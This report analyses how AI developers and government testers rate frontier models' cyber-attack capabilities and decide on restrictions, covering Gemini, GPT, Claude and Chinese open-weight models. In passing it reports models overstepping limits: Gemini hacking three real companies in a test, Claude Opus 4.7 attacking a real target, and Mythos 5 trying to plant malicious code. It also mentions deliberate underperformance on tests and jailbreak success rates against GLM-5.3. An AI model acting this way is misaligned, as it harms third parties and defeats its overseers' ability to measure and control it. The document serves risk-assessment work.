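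Google has a separate label, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", for models whose status is uncertain, and it treats those models as if they had reached the level. It did not apply this label to Gemini 3 Pro's cyber capability, so it was claiming to have ruled out the CCL with a margin for error. OpenAI said it could not do the same for its High tier when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex three months later.

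Google again found that its next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached the alert threshold but did not provide enough uplift for the CCL. The model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks AI companies' documents, reports "an increase in cyber capabilities compared to Gemini 3 Pro".

### Gemini 4 and the Fairwind Program

On 2 September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced the Fairwind Program, which lets governments and trusted partners use Google's cyber defence tools. A month later, Google gave the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, to a select group of defenders in the programme. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that they got it without the usual guardrails. Google said Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals around the world use.

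Google's formal assessment of Argon against the cyber CCL is in the cybersecurity chapter of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The result can't be inferred from Google's decision to give vetted defenders access first. That decision would make sense if Argon had reached the CCL, but also if it were only at the alert threshold and Google wanted to give defenders a head start.

The report lists several layers of safeguards: training, filters that operate while the model runs, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, controls on the model's own actions, and trusted access. It also evaluates how well the cyber safeguards cover the relevant requests and resist jailbreaks, and includes a method for judging how severe a jailbreak is. The disagreement over Claude Fable 5 in June had shown why developers need such a method.

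Google published a separate safety post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), on 13 October, 12 days after Kovacs reported the first release. The full report is dated only "October 2026", so it may have appeared after defenders received the model. That would not necessarily have broken Google's framework, which lets the company skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers.

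Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, announced the second model, Carbon, on 28 October as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. It scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of work on software flaws, and went first to vetted users who were members of Fairwind, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*. By 10 November, Google had opened it to paying developers and businesses, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*, so defenders had less than two weeks' head start. The benchmark score does not place Carbon in a tier, because Google's threshold depends on harm rather than public test scores.

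### What outside testers found

Google says independent specialists tested Gemini 3 Pro using their own methods. It compared their findings with its own, used them in its decisions about the CCLs and concluded that they confirmed its approach. The testers had an earlier version of the model, which Google considered similar enough to the final one. Google did not name the testers, which drew an objection on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog that they could otherwise have confirmed the basic facts at launch. The complaint is fair, because readers can't weigh an anonymous tester's findings against its record and other results, as they can with AISI or Irregular.

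One outside test of Gemini became public because the model broke into the systems of three real companies. Irregular ran the test in May 2026 and meant it to target a fictional company. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) traces the break-ins to the same two set-up mistakes at Irregular that had led an OpenAI model to attack a real website. In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two, it used login details left in public code repositories.

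Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, that it caused no damage, and that this was not a case of misalignment. If the model did stop then, it behaved better than Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised a real target in a similar test and attacked anyway. But Anthropic gave a similarly mild explanation for its own models' conduct and later withdrew it, so the Gemini transcripts would be worth seeing.

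Google confirmed the incident on 18 September, about four months after it happened. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) credits the Wall Street Journal with reporting it first. By then, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), Google was one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed such a lapse.

Like Claude's break-ins through weak passwords, these provide little evidence about the model's tier. A score from the same round of tests would have been more useful. The Gemini 4 report has a section on independent cyber testing, but neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published its own cyber results for Gemini 4. Results from AISI's hardest cyber range would allow a direct comparison, but the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only OpenAI models.

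### Gemini 3 Pro under OpenAI's wording

Gemini 3 Pro's scores show how much a model's classification depends on the wording of the threshold. Under Google's wording, the model stays below the CCL if it doesn't make high-impact attacks easy enough to add severe expected harm. It finished none of the 13 newer challenges, which supports placing it below the CCL because someone would still have to do part of the work.

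Under OpenAI's wording, a model can reach High in two main ways. The first is by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, and the zero is evidence against that. The second is by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, which doesn't require a complete operation. Solving 11 of 12 professional-level challenges might be evidence of the second, but only if enough of them required the model to find and exploit realistic flaws. The benchmark also covers reconnaissance and avoiding detection, and the total doesn't show which skills the model used.

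OpenAI's own decisions don't settle the matter either. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex both scored zero on CyScenarioBench, but OpenAI rated only GPT-5.3-Codex High, partly because of its CVE-Bench score. It would help a great deal to have a comparable result for Gemini 3 Pro, and to know how many attempts it needed for each challenge and what defences it faced.

Based on the published scores, Gemini 3 Pro could reasonably have been rated either below High or, as a precaution, High. Neither rating would contradict Google's verdict, because a model can automate the search for useful flaws, and so qualify as High, without adding enough expected harm to reach Google's CCL.

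### A warning that stays on

The main benefit of a warning line is that a developer can add safeguards before it is certain that a model has reached the threshold. A developer with a single threshold must either set it low and burden harmless models, or set it high and risk noticing the danger too late. Google had cyber safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro even though it believed the model was below the CCL, so the public had some protection if that belief was wrong.

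The objection is that a developer can keep giving successive models the "alert" label as their capability rises. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, but both got the same label. An alert is supposed to mean that the next assessment might find that a model has reached the CCL. After several alerts in a row, outsiders can't tell whether the models are approaching the CCL or Google set the warning line far too low.

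Google's handling of biological and chemical risk strengthens the objection. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for that category, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro then did better on some of the biology tests but did not set off the alert, because Google had meanwhile revised its framework to focus on real-world harm. The revision may well have been an improvement, but a more capable model received a lower classification under a rule that its own developer had changed.

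None of this shows that Google's cyber verdicts were wrong. An early warning will naturally stay on for some time, and Google introduced harder challenges when the old ones became too easy. Setting and evaluating such thresholds can also be challenging, as *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members all have such frameworks.

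Google could answer much of the objection by publishing each new model's score on the same hard challenges, along with the result that would make it declare the CCL reached. If three successive models solved zero, four and nine of the 13 challenges, the word "alert" would matter much less, because anyone could see how quickly the models were approaching the CCL.

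## Open-weight models: worst-case testing and models with no published tier

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control access to the models discussed so far, so they can respond to a mistaken rating by tightening a filter, banning an account or withdrawing the model. These measures don't work for an open-weight model once people have downloaded its parameters. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to account for this by training its open model gpt-oss to be as good at hacking as it could, then comparing the result with its High threshold. Chinese companies have since released much more capable open models, apparently without assigning any of them a cyber tier.

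### A rating that nobody can correct later

Refusals are the only safeguard that comes with every copy of an open-weight model, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that anyone who has the weights can often train them away. The model's tier therefore has to reflect what it could do after a skilled attacker had removed its refusals and trained it further. OpenAI would not have the filters, monitoring and bans it relied on for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5, so it would have almost nothing to put in a Safeguards Report, and a High rating would nearly rule out release.

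Rating an open model too high also does harm, because organisations benefit from being able to run open models privately, adapt them and keep access to them. That last advantage became more obvious in June 2026, when a US directive led Anthropic to cut off every user of Claude Fable 5.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tested the larger of its two gpt-oss models. They modified the model as an attacker might who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They called this "malicious fine-tuning". They removed the refusals from two versions of the model and gave one of them extra training on 264 hacking exercises.

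OpenAI held back a set of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks for the final tests and also used five small cyber ranges. It compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its High tier.

The extra training made little difference. Scores on the professional tasks rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss stayed below o3. In the cyber ranges, every model scored zero without hints. Removing refusals did not help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. It failed mostly because of errors such as misjudging how long a command would take or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

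Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per task to solve 75% of the professional tasks. An attacker searching open-source code on a private machine could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden in a live network probably could not.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the cyber capabilities of every model they had evaluated were "meaningfully below" High. OpenAI considered these results as part of the evidence for its separate formal decision, and released the weights. The scores of zero in the cyber ranges strongly support the conclusion about automating whole operations. The evidence on finding and exploiting real flaws is more limited, because the training data contained no real zero-days and the tests relied on prepared exercises.

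The model also worked with fairly simple software and had no subagents. Better software can matter a great deal, as compaction did for OpenAI's closed models later that year. When such a method appears, a developer can retest a closed model and move it to a higher tier. With gpt-oss, attackers can add the new method to weights they already have, so the original rating needed a margin for techniques not yet invented.

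Outside scrutiny of the cyber work is hard to assess. METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a co-author of CVE-Bench, gave feedback, but the paper's acknowledgements do not describe it. SecureBio also helped run tests, but only in biology.

CAISI later published cyber scores for the ordinary version of gpt-oss, in a December 2025 report on another model. On CVE-Bench, gpt-oss scored 42.2%, compared with 65.6% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, it scored 49.5%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. These scores are consistent with OpenAI's view that gpt-oss was well behind the leading closed models, but gpt-oss also beat every DeepSeek model in CAISI's table on both tests. Wallace and colleagues had judged the added risk to be small partly by comparing gpt-oss with other open models, but for cyber they compared it only with o3.

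They did see the danger in relying on such comparisons. A series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach High or Critical without any single release looking like a big step.

### What Chinese developers publish

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM) do not appear to publish cyber tiers or any threshold that would stop them from releasing a model. When Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results for cyber capability or safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

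Z.ai was more careful with its next model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and quoted one observer who saw Chinese risk management becoming "more sophisticated". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that Z.ai released the weights under the permissive MIT licence after the two weeks.

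The delay resembles a precautionary classification, since Z.ai recognised a dangerous capability and changed the release because of it. But Z.ai does not appear to have said what result would have made it keep the weights private. Its screening and monitoring also protect only the service it runs, and a user who runs their own copy of the model can leave them out.

Z.ai did publish some test scores this time. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, but this shows little about its ability to build exploits. Claude Opus 4.8 also does well on CyberGym, though it is far worse than Mythos 5 at building exploits.

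Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has published a scheme that grades such risks into green, yellow and red zones. The scheme appears in its report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites. A zone could serve the same purpose as a tier if a developer adopted it and attached duties to it. Otherwise it is an outside opinion, and DeepSeek or Moonshot could release a model in any zone.

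### CAISI's measurements

In the absence of official tiers, the most regular public measurements come from CAISI:

| Open-weight model | Report | Cyber test | Score | Leading US score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | September 2025 | Cybench | 40% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| **Kimi K2 Thinking** | December 2025 | Cybench | 40% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | May 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
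| **GLM-5.2** | July 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 70.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| **GLM-5.2** | July 2026 | ExploitBench | 21.4% | 57.2% (Mythos Preview) |
| **Kimi K3** | July 2026 | ExploitBench | 32.2% | 76.2% (average of top models) |

CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks. Alibaba is missing from the table because CAISI tested a Qwen model only for censorship in its December report.

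To turn such scores into a lag, CAISI uses a method from educational testing, with models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. It estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, so that the chance of success is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then looks for the date when the best US models had the same ability as the Chinese model.

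CAISI (2026) used this method to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. That estimate combines five subjects, including cyber. CAISI estimated GLM-5.2's cyber ability separately and found it similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

A four-month lag can still mean a large gap in ability. Mythos Preview, which came out between those two models, scored well over twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench.

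The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never reached full code execution on ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. Shen (2026) emphasised this gap in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

But Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. No model had done that before April. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, about as far as Opus 4.6. Moonshot published the weights soon afterwards, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Open models were less than four months behind in first completing the attack, but they had not caught up with Mythos Preview in building exploits.

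CAISI's newest assessment, from 17 September, covers GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that CAISI considered it the most capable open-weight model for cyber.

### Whether CAISI's figures can be trusted

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and the president's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was "clear that American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's position gives it reasons to present Chinese models as weak and also as dangerous.

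DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with US models released two months earlier, rather than the eight months CAISI estimated. Both developers and testers can influence such a result by choosing the tests. CAISI responded that it had committed to its tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. Its suite also included non-public tests, whose answers a model is less likely to have trained on.

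CAISI's evidence is weaker on cyber. It ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and estimated the rest of the score. It based its overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on that test in one report and 24% in a second report two weeks later, a bigger difference than would be expected from the published margin of error.

Other testers broadly agree with CAISI, however:

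| Tester | Model | Estimated cyber lag |
|---|---|---|
| **AISI** | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months on short tasks, more than 7 on a cyber range |
| **AISI** | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on a cyber range |
| **Epoch AI** | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on short tasks. AISI has worked with CAISI, but Epoch AI is a private research group with its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used that index for the estimate above. Their agreement with CAISI makes it unlikely that CAISI's institutional interest greatly distorted its cyber results. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed.

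All these figures probably understate what an attacker could do, because CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place and AISI made no special effort to bring out their full ability. Neither published a worst-case test like OpenAI's. The gpt-oss results suggest that further training might add little, and GLM-5.2 already attempted every exploit-building task CAISI gave it. But the gpt-oss results come from a single experiment on a weaker model, so they are poor evidence about GLM-5.3.

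### Where OpenAI's tiers would put these models

On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated High as a precaution and released only with extra safeguards. The comparison is imperfect because GLM-5.2 was weaker on long attacks, but a developer following OpenAI's rules would have had trouble ruling out a High rating for GLM-5.2.

The case is stronger for GLM-5.3. Firefox is open source, so the code for a security fix can become public before users receive the update, which lets attackers study the fix to learn about the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than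 twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits.

It is easier to exploit a flaw revealed by a published fix than to discover one, so Lee's result does not establish either of OpenAI's two main grounds for a High rating, but it does make a precautionary High rating reasonable. A Critical rating would be much harder to defend. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, although that was Irregular's best result for an open model.

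### How long a restriction can help

Restricting a closed model does not stop other developers from reaching the same capability, so the restriction can protect people only until an open model catches up. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public on 7 April 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, one of similar strength would appear between early August and early November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August.

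Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in September that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had "now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, whereas the same attacks failed against Claude. Anthropic sells a competing closed model and had a restriction to justify, so independent estimates are better evidence of whether GLM-5.3 had caught up.

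Epoch AI's estimate does not settle this. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote on 23 October that the best open model scored about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Six to seven months before that date is about when Mythos Preview was released, but six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release is January or February, before Mythos Preview's jump in ability. AISI also warned that its lag estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

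A lead of a few months can still matter when models improve this quickly. AISI estimated in February that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the leader can handle tasks only about a third to a half as long. OpenAI was already preparing to release Astra by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. A developer that restricts each new model can keep the newest abilities from most attackers for a while, even as older ones become freely available.

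How much that helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Anthropic's Glasswing partners used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Each flaw endangers users until the software's maker releases a fix and they install it. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits all used flaws that already had a fix.

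## Which criteria should trigger stricter controls

Restricting a closed model gives defenders a few months before open models catch up, and legitimate users pay for that time by doing without the model. A developer therefore needs a good reason to restrict one model and not another. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four kinds of threshold that could supply one:

- **Compute thresholds** set a limit on the computing power used in training. They are the easiest to measure, but more computing power doesn't always mean more danger.
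- **Capability thresholds** describe what a model can do.
- **Outcome thresholds** describe a particular attack and how far the model helps someone carry it out.
- **Risk thresholds** set an unacceptable probability or size of harm. They are the most direct, but nobody can estimate future harm reliably.

Most developers use capability thresholds as a compromise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies, none of them Chinese, and lists capability thresholds first among the elements the policies share. But setting a capability threshold doesn't settle what evidence should count as showing that a model has reached it.

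### A complete attack on real systems

The Frontier Model Forum found that developers' cyber thresholds are mostly based on two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and completing an attack without human help. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major step. If a model has broken into a well-defended system by itself, that is more direct evidence of its ability than a benchmark result.

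Meta's policy describes the target more precisely than OpenAI's term "hardened" does. Its first cyber threshold is the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor login, both of which a tester can check. But Meta doesn't specify whether the network must have a security team, and the lack of one was the main weakness of AISI's Zero Energy test.

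Evidence for this criterion comes late. At Hugging Face, the attack that demonstrated the capability also caused the harm. An authorized laboratory test avoids that, but it requires experts, days of computing and a good set-up, and a model may fail because any of these was inadequate. A complete attack should therefore be enough to trigger the strictest controls, but a developer shouldn't wait for one, and OpenAI didn't with Astra.

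### Scores on component tests

Tests of single skills can give much earlier warning. A developer can run them on every version of a model and set the threshold before seeing the result, which makes wishful judgment less likely.

However, a high score on a cyber test doesn't show how much easier a real attack has become. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tried to address this problem at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They analysed more than 12,000 real cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, and chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware. They then looked for the stages that take an attacker the most time, effort or expertise, and chose tests that measure whether AI removes these bottlenecks.

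Researchers gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges. It solved 11: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale. They also found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access to a machine.

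An average score can also mislead by hiding bottlenecks. Astra had mastered Irregular's short exploit challenges but was still poor at evasion, which would seriously hinder an attack on a bank with a good security team.

Even better-chosen tests go out of date. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in what appears to be the same set for which Rodriguez and colleagues had reported only one solved eight months earlier. A score near a threshold can also fall on either side of it by chance, as the three-point difference between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Component scores work best as a screen. A model that fails easy tests despite good elicitation can skip the expensive ones, while a high score should lead to expert testing, with temporary controls until that testing is finished.

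### Uplift over the tools attackers already have

A very capable model may add little danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Amazon's threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, accounts for this. A model reaches the threshold if it gives "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive operations. The help must go beyond publicly available research and tools, and must let the attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. This criterion reflects the harm a release would cause more closely than a test score does.

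*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out a method that estimates uplift by comparing the modeled risk from a type of attack with and without AI. The method separately estimates uplift in how well attacks work, how many there are, and what they target. It then combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, which calculates how uncertainty about one factor affects the others.

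The separate factors matter because their effects multiply. In a simplified example, 100 criminal groups each attempt ten serious attacks a year, 1% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $50 million a year. If a model lets the groups attempt twice as many attacks and doubles their success rate to 2%, the damage rises to $200 million, although either change alone would raise it only to $100 million.

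However, the inputs are mostly expert guesses, and developers' policies don't define terms such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material". The Forum notes that this leaves each developer to decide how much uplift is acceptable. It adds that most thresholds concern low-skilled attackers and omit highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may gain less from a model but could do the most harm. It is also unclear whether to count the help one attacker gets or the combined effect on thousands of novices.

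Comparing a model with existing tools is also a problem because every release raises the baseline for the next. Ten models could each add a little uplift without any of them crossing the threshold, a danger that Wallace and colleagues recognised for open-weight models. A developer can avoid this by using two baselines. It would assign the tier by comparing the model with the tools available on a fixed date, and consider current rivals only when deciding whether withholding the model would help anyone. Google similarly measures uplift against a world without generative AI. Even then, an uplift estimate is better suited to choosing how strict the controls should be than to triggering them, because staff may have only days to decide.

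### Cost and reliability of success

Complicated attacks have long taken a lot of time, skill and money, which has protected many potential victims. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI's main cyber danger is that it could drastically reduce these requirements. They propose tracking them the way statisticians track inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks in place of household goods. For each stage of an attack, a tester would measure how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the user needs and how easily the model can repeat the task on other targets.

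This would show progress that a tier label does not capture. For instance, both Astra models are rated Critical, but the newer one beat Zero Energy at less than half the median cost.

Testers should report cost and reliability separately. A hypothetical model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at $50 each and another that succeeds in 50% at $500 each would both cost an average of $1,000 per success, so they would be equally useful to someone searching for flaws on a private machine. But in a monitored network, each failed attempt might have a 20% chance of exposing the attacker's operation. With a success rate *s* and a detection risk *d*, the chance of succeeding before exposure is *s*/(*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*), which is about 21% for the first model and 83% for the second.

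When a developer cuts the price of running a model, the risk rises even though the model's skills are the same, because attacks become cheaper. But attackers have other expenses, such as servers, stolen accounts and moving the ransom. Once the model costs less than these, further price cuts hardly change the total. The price cuts that matter most are those that let people carry out attacks they previously couldn't afford.

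### Safeguards in the release configuration

Anthropic used this criterion when it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners. If only the underlying model counted, developers would have much less reason to build good filters.

A filter's protection can disappear suddenly, and its strength is hard to quantify. The time experts need to find a jailbreak is more informative than a refusal rate, but it depends on who the experts are, what access they have and which tasks they attempt.

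These are good reasons to separate the choice of tier from the decision to release. The tier should depend on what the model can do without safeguards, and it should determine how the developer protects the weights and controls internal use. The decision to release should depend on how the safeguards performed when outsiders attacked the exact version the public will get. If someone later finds a serious jailbreak, the developer should stop relying on those results until it has fixed the flaw and had the safeguards retested.

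### Observed conduct

Capability tests did not predict that Mythos 5 would try to put malicious code into a real open-source project. A model that ignores limits can do harm without a malicious user, so developers should consider how it behaves before giving it long tasks, internet access or control over other systems.

Even a low rate of harmful actions matters when a model performs many tasks. A model that takes a seriously harmful action in one task out of 10,000 will do so about 100 times in a million tasks. A developer that plans a wide release should therefore set a limit on the expected number of such actions, not only on their rate.

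A model's conduct varies greatly with its instructions and software, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in. Developers that monitor their models closely will also find more misconduct. If every discovery led to tighter controls, careful developers would face stricter rules than careless ones. An outside tester could reduce both problems by putting every model through the same scenarios, and a duty to report incidents would remove the advantage of not looking for misconduct. But good conduct shouldn't lower a model's cyber tier, because a criminal can give the model a harmful goal.

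### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Developers often have to decide whether to restrict a model before they know whether it has a dangerous capability. How sure they should be depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Let *L* be the harm if someone misuses the unrestricted model, *C* the loss from restricting it and *p* the probability of that harm. An unrestricted release has an expected harm of *pL*, so a restriction that would prevent the harm completely is worthwhile when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

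For example, if *C* is $20 million and *L* is $1 billion, *C*/*L* is 2%. The developer should then restrict the model even if it is 97% sure that a release would do no such harm.

The 2% is the probability of harm, not the probability that the model has the capability. Suppose a model with the capability would have a 10% chance of causing the harm if released without restrictions, and a model without it would have none. The developer should then restrict the model if the chance that it has the capability is above 20%, because 20% of 10% is 2%. "Cannot rule out" is a usable rule if it means "cannot get the probability below 20%". Taken literally, it would be far too strict, because no test reduces that probability to zero.

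Failing a test can reduce the probability that a model has the capability, but often by less than one might expect. For example, staff might start with a 50% chance that the model is capable and use a test that a capable model would pass 70% of the time and an incapable one never would. If the model fails, the chance falls to (0.5 × 0.3)/(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5), or about 23%, which is still too high for an unrestricted release. Failing a second, independent test would lower it to about 8%. A second test with the same poor prompts or missing tools would lower it much less, so developers have good reason to use an outside tester with different methods. A model may also underperform deliberately, which makes a failure weaker evidence that it lacks the capability.

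The simple rule omits several things that can move the line a long way:

- **Defenders' losses.** Restricting a model also keeps it from people who would use it to fix flaws. If that adds $30 million in expected damage, *C* rises to $50 million and the line to 5%. Trusted access can reduce this cost.
- **Uncertain harm.** *L* should be the average over possible outcomes, not the most likely one. With a 90% chance that misuse costs $100 million and a 10% chance that it costs $10 billion, the average is $1.09 billion and the line is about 1.8%. A developer that used the most likely figure would put it at 20%.
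- **Very large harm.** OpenAI's framework covers harm in the hundreds of billions of dollars. At $200 billion, the line is 0.01%, and nobody can tell a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.1%. The formula then gives little guidance.
- **Partial restrictions.** A developer can also add filters or limit some uses, and doesn't have to choose between full release and none.

The last of these deserves its own illustration. Suppose that a filter costs $5 million and removes 60% of the risk, while withholding the model costs $20 million and removes all of it:

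| | Cost | Risk removed | Cheapest overall when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unrestricted release** | None | None | Below about 0.8% |
| **Release with a filter** | $5 million | 60% | About 0.8% to 3.75% |
| **No public release** | $20 million | 100% | Above 3.75% |

The threshold for withholding the model now rises from 2% to 3.75%, because the filter removes much of the risk for less money. If testers find that the filter removes only 20% of the risk, it is never the best choice, and the threshold returns to 2%. The case for releasing Fable 5 publicly therefore depended heavily on how well its filter worked. For an open-weight model, where a mistake is permanent, it is worth paying more for another round of tests.

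### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

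Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at each of *N* places, its loss is −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in AI harness the intelligence that comes from this kind of prediction. He published OpenAI's own figures to start the comparison.

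*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This suggests that perplexity could give early warning of a jump in general ability.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but had three objections to using loss as a limit. The most important is that it doesn't register what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version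 of Epoch AI's general index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | About 0.90 | 127 |
| **o1** | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | About 0.90 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound.

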